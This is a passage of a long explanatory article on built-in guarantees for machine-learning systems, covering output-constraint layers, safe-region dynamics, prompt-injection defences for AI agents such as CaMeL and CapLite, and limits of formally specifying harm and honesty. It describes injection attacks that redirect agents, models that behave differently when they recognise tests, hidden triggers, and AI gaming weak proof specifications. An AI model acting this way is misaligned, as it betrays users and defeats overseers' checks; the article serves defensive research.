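y − a·ReLU(a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

Suppose two pumps may deliver at most 10 litres per second between them, and the network proposes 8 and 6. The total is 4 too high, so a final layer subtracts 2 from each and returns 6 and 4. If the proposal is already within the limit, the layer leaves it unchanged. The same method works for several limits that depend on the input, if they are linearly independent. Min and Azizan proved that such a network can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. The layer guarantees only that the output obeys the limits, not that the limits are correct or that 6 and 4 is a sensible choice.

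If the output is an action, a filter can check it against a list of actions permitted in the current state and replace it with a safe one if it isn't listed. This works only if the sensors measure the state correctly and a safe action always exists. A car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the filter intervenes only when the car is 30 metres from a wall, every available action ends in a crash. The filter must therefore keep the car in states from which it can still stop.

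### Staying within a safe region

Control engineers call a region an invariant set if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, designed a network that learns how a machine moves and comes with regions of this kind. The property is

if z(0) is in C and ‖u(t)‖ ≤ ρ at all times, then z(t) is in C at all times.

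Here z is the state of the learned model, u is the external input (such as a motor command), and ρ is the strongest input that the guarantee covers. Every state in C must also correspond to a safe output.

The network learns an energy H(z) and moves the state according to

dz/dt = (J − R)·∇H + G·u.

The matrix J moves energy around inside the system, R acts as friction, and G determines how the input enters. The architecture forces J to be skew-symmetric (Jᵀ = −J) and R to be positive semidefinite, so that vᵀ·J·v = 0 and vᵀ·R·v ≥ 0 for every vector v. The energy therefore changes at the rate

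dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ·R·∇H + ∇Hᵀ·G·u.

The first term is never positive, so only the input can add energy. Let C be the region around a low point of H where the energy is below a chosen level. To leave C, the system must gain energy at the boundary, which it cannot do if the input is too weak to overcome the friction there. The limit ρ on the input's size is the smallest value of ∇Hᵀ·R·∇H / ‖Gᵀ·∇H‖ on the boundary.

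In one dimension, with H = z²/2, R = 0.5 and G = 1, the dynamics are dz/dt = −0.5·z + u. If C is the interval from −2 to 2, then at its boundary friction removes energy at a rate of 0.5 × 2² = 2, and the input adds energy at a rate of at most 2·|u|. The state therefore stays in C as long as |u| ≤ 1.

For every setting of the weights, the architecture guarantees only that friction never adds energy and that the regions are bounded. The value of ρ depends on the trained weights, so it has to be calculated after training, and it can be zero if the friction vanishes somewhere on the boundary.

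Betteti and colleagues tested the design by training models on half-second flight recordings from a small drone. When predicting five seconds of flight, the constrained model had an error of 369, compared with 1,364 for an unconstrained network. On a type of manoeuvre missing from the training data, the constrained model was less accurate over the first half second, but its error then levelled off while the unconstrained network's error grew rapidly. The constraint reduced accuracy on another standard test, Silverbox, where the error was 0.422 and the best published result was 0.293.

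Betteti and colleagues point out that the certificates apply to the learned model and not automatically to the real machine. The calculation can allow for the difference between the two if that difference can be bounded. In the one-dimensional example, an error of up to 0.4 in dz/dt would reduce the permitted input from 1 to 0.6. Finding such a bound for a real drone is a separate problem.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions

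An AI agent may read emails and web pages that anyone can write, and then send messages or make payments, so a prompt injection in that text can do real harm. The strongest current defences withhold the untrusted text from the part of the system that chooses the actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

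1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that calls tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it asks a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
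4. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels and allow or block the call.

The first two steps provide control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a new branch.

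Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and send him the text "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker's message cannot cause a payment, because the program contains no payment step. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To prevent this, a rule in step 4 has to block all addresses that come from untrusted text, including Bob's.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured this trade-off in *The LLMbda Calculus*, using the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. They ran CaMeL with two language models on 16 tasks, three times each. With the rules off, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks, and attackers succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. With the rules on, no attack succeeded in 588 runs, but task success fell to 37.5% for both models. Most of the protection therefore came from fixing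 the plan in advance. The rules stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL also relies on the agent's own model to write a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well 15 open models, most of them small, can do this. In three of the other defences in the table, the agent's model writes a list of permitted calls (Progent), a graph of planned calls (IPIGuard) or a planned sequence with a checklist (DRIFT).

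| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

When a model wrote bad rules for Progent, IPIGuard or DRIFT, attacks got through. Larger models did not solve this. In the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks on Progent rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models grew, because larger models were more likely to follow injected instructions. CaMeL's mistakes mostly led to unfinished tasks rather than successful attacks. With one model, 68% of CaMeL runs never produced a working program.

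In CapLite, ordinary code, not the model, derives the rules from the tool descriptions. The model must commit to every action that sends, pays or changes something before it reads any tool result. The code carries out an action only if its recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. If a needed value appears only in a tool result, CapLite prompts the user to confirm it. Nobody answered these prompts in the tests, so they counted as failures.

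Stronger models lose less performance under these restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### How untrusted text gets back in

Withheld text can still reach a model indirectly, as the applicant's religion can. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first agent coordinated the others, the second read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its instructions to the third agent, which treated everything it received as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the third agent as a trusted request, and the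 agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The solution was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so these attacks were probably too weak to test the best models.

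Information can also leak without being labeled. Suppose a program sets a variable to true and changes it to false only if the user's balance is low. If the variable stays true, it reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret in this case, because it adds labels only on the branch that runs. Their small programming language for agents closes this gap. They proved in Lean that it guarantees noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs does not change the probabilities of the trusted outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

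Full noninterference would rule out some ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. The language therefore lets a program explicitly accept an untrusted value. With this exception allowed, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot prevent this, because the agent did what the user asked.

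*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, which an agent meets if every leak it has would also occur if its model never obeyed untrusted text. A computer-checked proof shows that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently gives up every tool an attacker could misuse. The proof assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance.

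### Agents that use screens and command lines

The guarantee is harder to use when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program without seeing the screen. The programs had to cover whatever might appear, so they averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

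An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan but can use a fake button to make the agent take the wrong branch. Rules about actions are little help here, because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

A similar problem may explain a negative result for agents that type commands. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, adapted CaMeL's approach to such agents and found no clear drop in successful attacks across five models. The result applies only to that adaptation, but it shows that a design can lose its protection when moved to a different kind of tool.

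Companies have begun to offer these methods to developers. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES, a design similar to CaMeL, for its Agent Framework. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A reply based on both gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking. Developers have to label each source of data, and FIDES treats any unlabeled source as trusted and public.

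### Marking data inside the model

Labels can also go inside the language model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the numbers that represent each data token before the first layer. It groups them in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, from (p, q) to (−q, p). Instruction tokens keep their original numbers. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks.

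The ASIDE paper compared six models with versions that marked data only by special tokens and a prompt. On average, ASIDE reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. It made no difference on RuLES, in which users try to make a model break its own rules.

ASIDE changes the architecture but comes with no proof that a model will ignore instructions in data. The rotation marks which tokens are data, and the trained weights determine how the model uses that information. In a model with order-invariant attention, by contrast, every layer preserves the symmetry, so no choice of weights can break it. ASIDE has a practical advantage over CaMeL because the model can read the untrusted text and respond to it freely. Zverev and colleagues suggest using both, since ASIDE could make CaMeL's quarantined model more resistant to injected instructions.

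### The properties side by side

| Property | What the structure guarantees | How | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from an input | Changing that input alone never changes the output | Leave the input out | No other input contains a copy of it | Correlated inputs lead to unequal outcomes |
| Monotonicity | The score never falls when one input rises and the others stay fixed | Non-negative weights or a lattice | The true risk behaves this way | Other inputs change too, or the score is inaccurate |
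| Valid format | Every finished text follows the grammar | Block tokens that break it | The grammar is right | The content is false |
| Numerical limits | The output always obeys the limits | Projection layer | The limits are correct and compatible | A poor choice within the limits |
| Permitted actions | The system carries out only actions on the list for the measured state | Filter | Correct measurements, and a safe action in every state | Harm from permitted actions |
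| Safe region | The model's state never leaves the region if inputs are weak enough | Learned energy with friction | A limit on inputs, calculated after training | The real machine differs from the model |
| Fixed plan | Untrusted text cannot add actions | The planner never reads it | Untrusted text has no other route to the planner | Wrong branches, recipients or message text |
| Approved recipients and amounts | Each one appears in the user's request or has the user's confirmation | Code compares them | The tool descriptions identify these fields | Harmful text in a message |

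All these guarantees concern things a program can identify, such as an input field, a token, a tool call, a label or a measured state. The designer has to make sure that these things correspond to what people care about. CaMeL, for example, enforces rules about text labelled as untrusted, and the attack on the team of agents worked because the text had lost its label. Nobody yet knows which variables to put in a rule for a property such as honesty.

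## Why most desired properties resist formal specification

Swapping two people's names in a story about a crime is a reversible transformation, like swapping two answer options. A series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, therefore proposes treating moral and legal consistency as equivariance.

Suppose a user writes that Anna has embezzled money, and a language model replies "Report Anna to the police". If the story names Ben instead, only the name in the reply should change. If the model writes only "Report this person to the police", the reply should stay the same for both names, so the rule reduces to invariance. The hope is that such rules would save training data, as they do for images. A model that has learned that it is wrong to kill someone and then eat a sandwich should not need another example in which the killer eats a burrito.

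The author thinks a name may be irrelevant to embezzlement, but is less sure about other crimes. If the victim of a random assault is called Ahmed rather than Colin, it may be reasonable to ask different questions, since a name can be a clue to a racist motive. The author also has no mechanism for building a moral rule into a network, and suggests starting with toy models that write two-word sentences.

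### Names are the easy case

Canonicalization can make a model's verdict invariant to names. A program can replace the first name in a story with "Person 1" and the second with "Person 2", run the model, and put the names back into the reply. Because the model never receives the names, swapping them cannot change the verdict, whatever the model's weights.

This guarantee has the same limits as leaving religion out of a credit application. A pronoun or a birthplace can still reveal something about the person, and the program may miss a nickname. The program also removes names that matter, as in a question about whether Napoleon broke a treaty. But the property is precise, because a program can list the names and find them in a text.

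Most moral rules depend on what someone did, and people can describe the same act in countless ways. The post *Alignment from equivariance II* reports this objection from critics of the idea. A slight change of wording can give a sentence a completely different representation inside a language model, even if the meaning stays the same.

### Why rewording is not a group

A group of meaning-preserving transformations would need changes that apply to every text, that a program can reverse and that never alter the right answer. Ordinary rewording does not meet all three conditions. Swapping "big" and "large" throughout a text is reversible, but it turns "my big sister" into "my large sister", which changes the meaning. A summary may preserve the main point of a text, but nobody can recover the original from it.

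In principle, one could define the group as all permutations of the set of texts that map each text to one with the same meaning. Each orbit would then contain every way of saying one thing. But specifying this group requires first deciding which texts have the same meaning, which is the original problem.

A designer might settle for a weaker rule, that the model must give the same answer whenever two texts differ only by a slight rewording. This rule has much larger consequences than it seems to. Consider whether Dana committed a crime in each of these cases:

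1. Dana secretly took £5,000 from the firm.
2. Dana took £5,000 from the firm without telling anyone.
3. Dana took £5,000 from the firm without asking anyone.
4. Dana took £5,000 from the firm without having to ask anyone.
5. Dana took £5,000 from the firm, as the contract allowed.

Each sentence is close to the one before it. If f is the model's answer and every step counts as a slight rewording, then

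f(1) = f(2) = f(3) = f(4) = f(5).

The model must give the same answer about a probable theft and an authorized payment. The same argument applies to any two texts connected by a chain of small changes, and if the chain is long enough, those could be almost any two texts. Real paraphrase avoids this problem only if "means the same" is exact, so that small differences never add up.

The designer therefore has to break the chain somewhere. The step from 3 to 4 is an obvious place, because "having to" adds the idea of permission. But a lawyer might object to the step from 1 to 2, since someone who tells nobody about a payment may still be entitled to it. These decisions are all part of the specification, and people will disagree about some of them.

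Another option is to limit how much the answer can change at each step, as a Lipschitz constant does. If the model's probability of a crime can change by at most 0.25 per step, it can fall from 0.95 to 0.05 over four steps, but a yes-or-no verdict still has to flip at some point. The limit also requires a measure of distance between meanings. Counting changed words does not work, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues encountered the same problem with images.

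*Alignment from equivariance II* suggests using translation instead. The model answers a yes-or-no question in English, translates the question into German and answers it again. If it says "yes" and "ja", it passes on that question. For longer answers, the model also judges whether its two answers are translations of each other.

This is a useful test of consistency, but it does not define meaning. Translation is not reversible, since German "du", "ihr" and "Sie" all become "you" in English. The model also does both the translating and the judging, so it can pass by making the same mistake in both languages, for example by answering "yes" to every yes-or-no question.

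### Harm depends on what happens next

Even a perfect definition of meaning would not be enough to define harm. Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how many painkillers they can take, and it gives them both the dose on the packet. That reply is dangerous for one of them, who is also taking a cold remedy that contains the same drug. A rule based only on the request and the reply must treat the two cases alike, so it will be too strict for one person or too lax for the other.

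*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) concludes that a rule forbidding a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice has to cover outcomes as well as outputs, and so needs a model of how the outputs affect the world. The paper also notes that harm is vague and that people sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

A definition also needs a baseline, because surgery injures a patient but may prevent something worse. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

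P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose a rule requires a system to leave people no worse off than if it does nothing. An operation that lowers a patient's risk of dying from 30% to 5% satisfies this rule. But so does a robot lifeguard that ignores a drowning swimmer, because ignoring the swimmer is doing nothing. Replacing "does nothing" with "does what a trained lifeguard would do" fixes this case, but someone then has to specify what a trained lifeguard would do.

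### Honesty depends on what the system believes

Suppose two AI systems inspect a bridge and both report that it is safe, when in fact it is about to collapse. The first system misread the sensor data. The second read them correctly and concealed the result. Only the second was dishonest, although the inputs and outputs were the same. Honesty is therefore not a property of the function from inputs to outputs. A specification has to refer to something inside the system:

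if the system asserts P, then it believes P.

To check this, a program would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network's weights and activations. Dalrymple and colleagues say that this is difficult for black-box models, and that the difficulty affects both "never lies" and "never gives advice that it believes to be harmful".

A designer could try to avoid the problem by forcing every answer to agree with a component labelled "belief". The architecture would guarantee that agreement, but not that the label is accurate, because training might store the rewarded answer in that component and keep the information that guides the system's actions somewhere else.

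Truthfulness compares an assertion with the facts, not with a belief. A program can check it for arithmetic claims because it can compute the facts. To check a claim about the bridge, the program would need information about the bridge's state.

### Behaving the same in tests and in use

Developers would also like a guarantee that a model behaves the same way when they test it and when people use it. This looks like an ordinary invariance:

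f(test version of x) = f(x) for every real situation x.

To build in a guarantee that a network behaves the same in tests as in real use, a designer has to specify how the two differ. Tests might contain invented names, unusually tidy files or old dates, and a program could remove each of these cues. But if the designer removes 20 cues and misses one, the network can still behave well when that cue is present and badly when it is absent, and no test that contains the cue will reveal the difference.

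Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because a system might recognize features that occur only in the test environment. Someone could also plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing it. People disagree about how often current models recognize tests. In November 2026, *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia*, a LessWrong post by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argued that frontier models are not very aware of being tested. How often models recognize tests affects how urgent the problem is, but a guarantee would still need a full list of the cues that could reveal a test.

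Replaying real requests in a test removes the differences between the test and real use in the first input. But once an agent acts, the tester has to simulate the results, which can introduce new cues that it is being tested. Complete invariance would also be the wrong goal, because some differences should affect behaviour. For example, an agent may freely delete a practice database but not a hospital's live one. Without a full specification, developers can use consistency training, but it doesn't guarantee invariance.

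### What a learned detector can guarantee

Since nobody can write down "harmful" as a formula, a designer might train a second network to recognize it. Let D(y) be the detector's score for a message y. Ordinary code can block every message with a score of 0.5 or more, and it is then easy to prove that

every message the system sends has D(y) < 0.5.

The proof is exact, but it is about the detector D, so the system can send a harmful message that D misses without breaking the rule. A network that converts each text to a standard statement of its meaning has the same weakness. If it converts "without asking" and "without having to ask" to the same statement, the system is guaranteed to confuse them.

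Errors that rarely matter in ordinary use can become serious when a system searches for the best way to reach a goal. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 harmful plans that would work better than any harmless one, and a detector catches 99% of them. Ten remain, and the planner will choose the best of those. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification for a system that is good at planning may have to be highly accurate.

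Collecting more human judgments may not solve this. Reward learning infers what people want from their choices or ratings and expresses it as a numerical reward. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data fit many different reward functions, even with infinite data.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* nevertheless proposes to give advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

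- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the proof can be about the action it proposes. Software can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't match.

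Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Level 4 uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to recognize human concepts, so it includes detectors like D. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that level 7 is within reach, and they recommend starting with narrow properties, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without the right credentials.

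They also argue that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts, a point from earlier work by co-author Sanjit Seshia and colleagues. For example, an engineer can state that a car must not hit anyone, if the world model contains the positions of the car and the people, even though nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

### The dispute over world models

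Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance rover's software before its 2021 landing on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the program, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

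Biology is much harder to model. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Proving that a new DNA sequence could never harm anyone would require a far more detailed model than anyone can build. A commenter replied that Dickson had chosen an unfairly broad version of the task, since one of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That property is much easier to specify, but it would not cover an unknown pathogen.

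*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. A model that allows for everything that could really happen is called a sound overapproximation, and a proof that covers every possibility in such a model also covers what actually happens.

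A calculation shows the strength and the drawback of this approach. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres from a car's path, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². If we assume that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, the car has 1.5 seconds to stop, so it may drive at up to 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). If we also allow for a sprinter at 10 m/s, the car has 0.3 seconds and may drive at only 1.5 m/s, about walking pace. The second guarantee covers more people, but few passengers would accept a car that slow.

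Almost any chatbot message might lead some reader to do something harmful, so a model of readers that allowed for every possible reaction would permit the chatbot to say almost nothing. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

A guarantee can also allow some risk. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that a specification can itself limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.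 The bound is reliable only if the estimate of ε is, and that estimate has to come from observation.

### The dispute over specifications

Even with better models of the world, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must never produce misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and it is unclear whether the definition of misinformation should include it.

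Broad properties are difficult to specify even when everything involved is software. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compared two properties of a program. The first, which programmers can state and prove, is that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. The second is that no sequence of innocent-looking requests from the program will trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet. Stating the second would require describing every way the program could harm every other system.

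Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the same discussion that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, instead of having to verify arbitrary systems. They can start with infrastructure, for example by proving that a device does not leak its cryptographic keys to a specified class of attackers. Another participant pointed out that this would be a partial solution, because an unaligned AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

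Critics of the larger programme often support this narrower goal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible". Another still saw value in applying the methods to software security.

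Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. That is a fair defence when comparing their approach with others, but it still leaves harm undefined. The two sides differ mainly in how far they expect specifications to extend beyond software and well-understood machines, and so far nobody has extended them to honesty or to harm in general.

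### Where the British programme stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024. Its original aim was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

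ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped its plan to develop specialized AI systems. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, writes that the programme moved £18 million from developing specialized systems to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

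The programme, due to end in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. One project Dalrymple proposed is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. ARIA attributes this focus to the pace of AI progress and the need for quick results, not to the difficulty of specifying harm. But cybersecurity is also a field where engineers can state many of the properties they want.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds research on how people can write and check specifications, and how groups with different preferences can agree on an acceptable level of risk.

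### When proofs become cheap

AI has already greatly reduced the work needed for some very long proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents rewrote it as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a formal proof language. They found and resolved 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

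Someone who trusts the checker does not have to read those 43.1 million lines, but still has to know what they prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of it, but accepts the statement itself as well-formed.

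The definitions that matter for the classification take up about 5,600 lines. When Xena's post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The author considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

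A statement can also be correct but different from what readers expect. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 of its mathematical results. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written translations of research papers into Lean, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

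A successful proof is weaker evidence that the statement is right for a safety property than for a mathematical theorem. A mistake in a mathematical definition often makes a theorem impossible to prove, but a mistake that weakens a safety specification makes the proof easier. For example, "the robot never harms anyone by acting" is easier to prove than "the robot never lets anyone drown", and a robot that stays switched off satisfies the first. Rewarding an AI for finished proofs would therefore encourage it to propose weak specifications. Mathematicians can also compare a formal theorem with the version in a paper, but no agreed text defines harm or honesty.

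Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful where a precise standard already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues' example is translating a program from C into Rust. The old program serves as most of the specification, because the new one has to do the same thing. Proofs about large neural networks may remain difficult even with more capable AI. Ammann suggests training a second network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A certificate could show, for example, that a controller keeps a power grid stable.

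AI can also help people improve a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could search for cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers. For the robot lifeguard, comparing "no worse than doing nothing" with "no worse than a trained lifeguard" could turn up the case of the ignored swimmer. People would then have to decide which answer they want.
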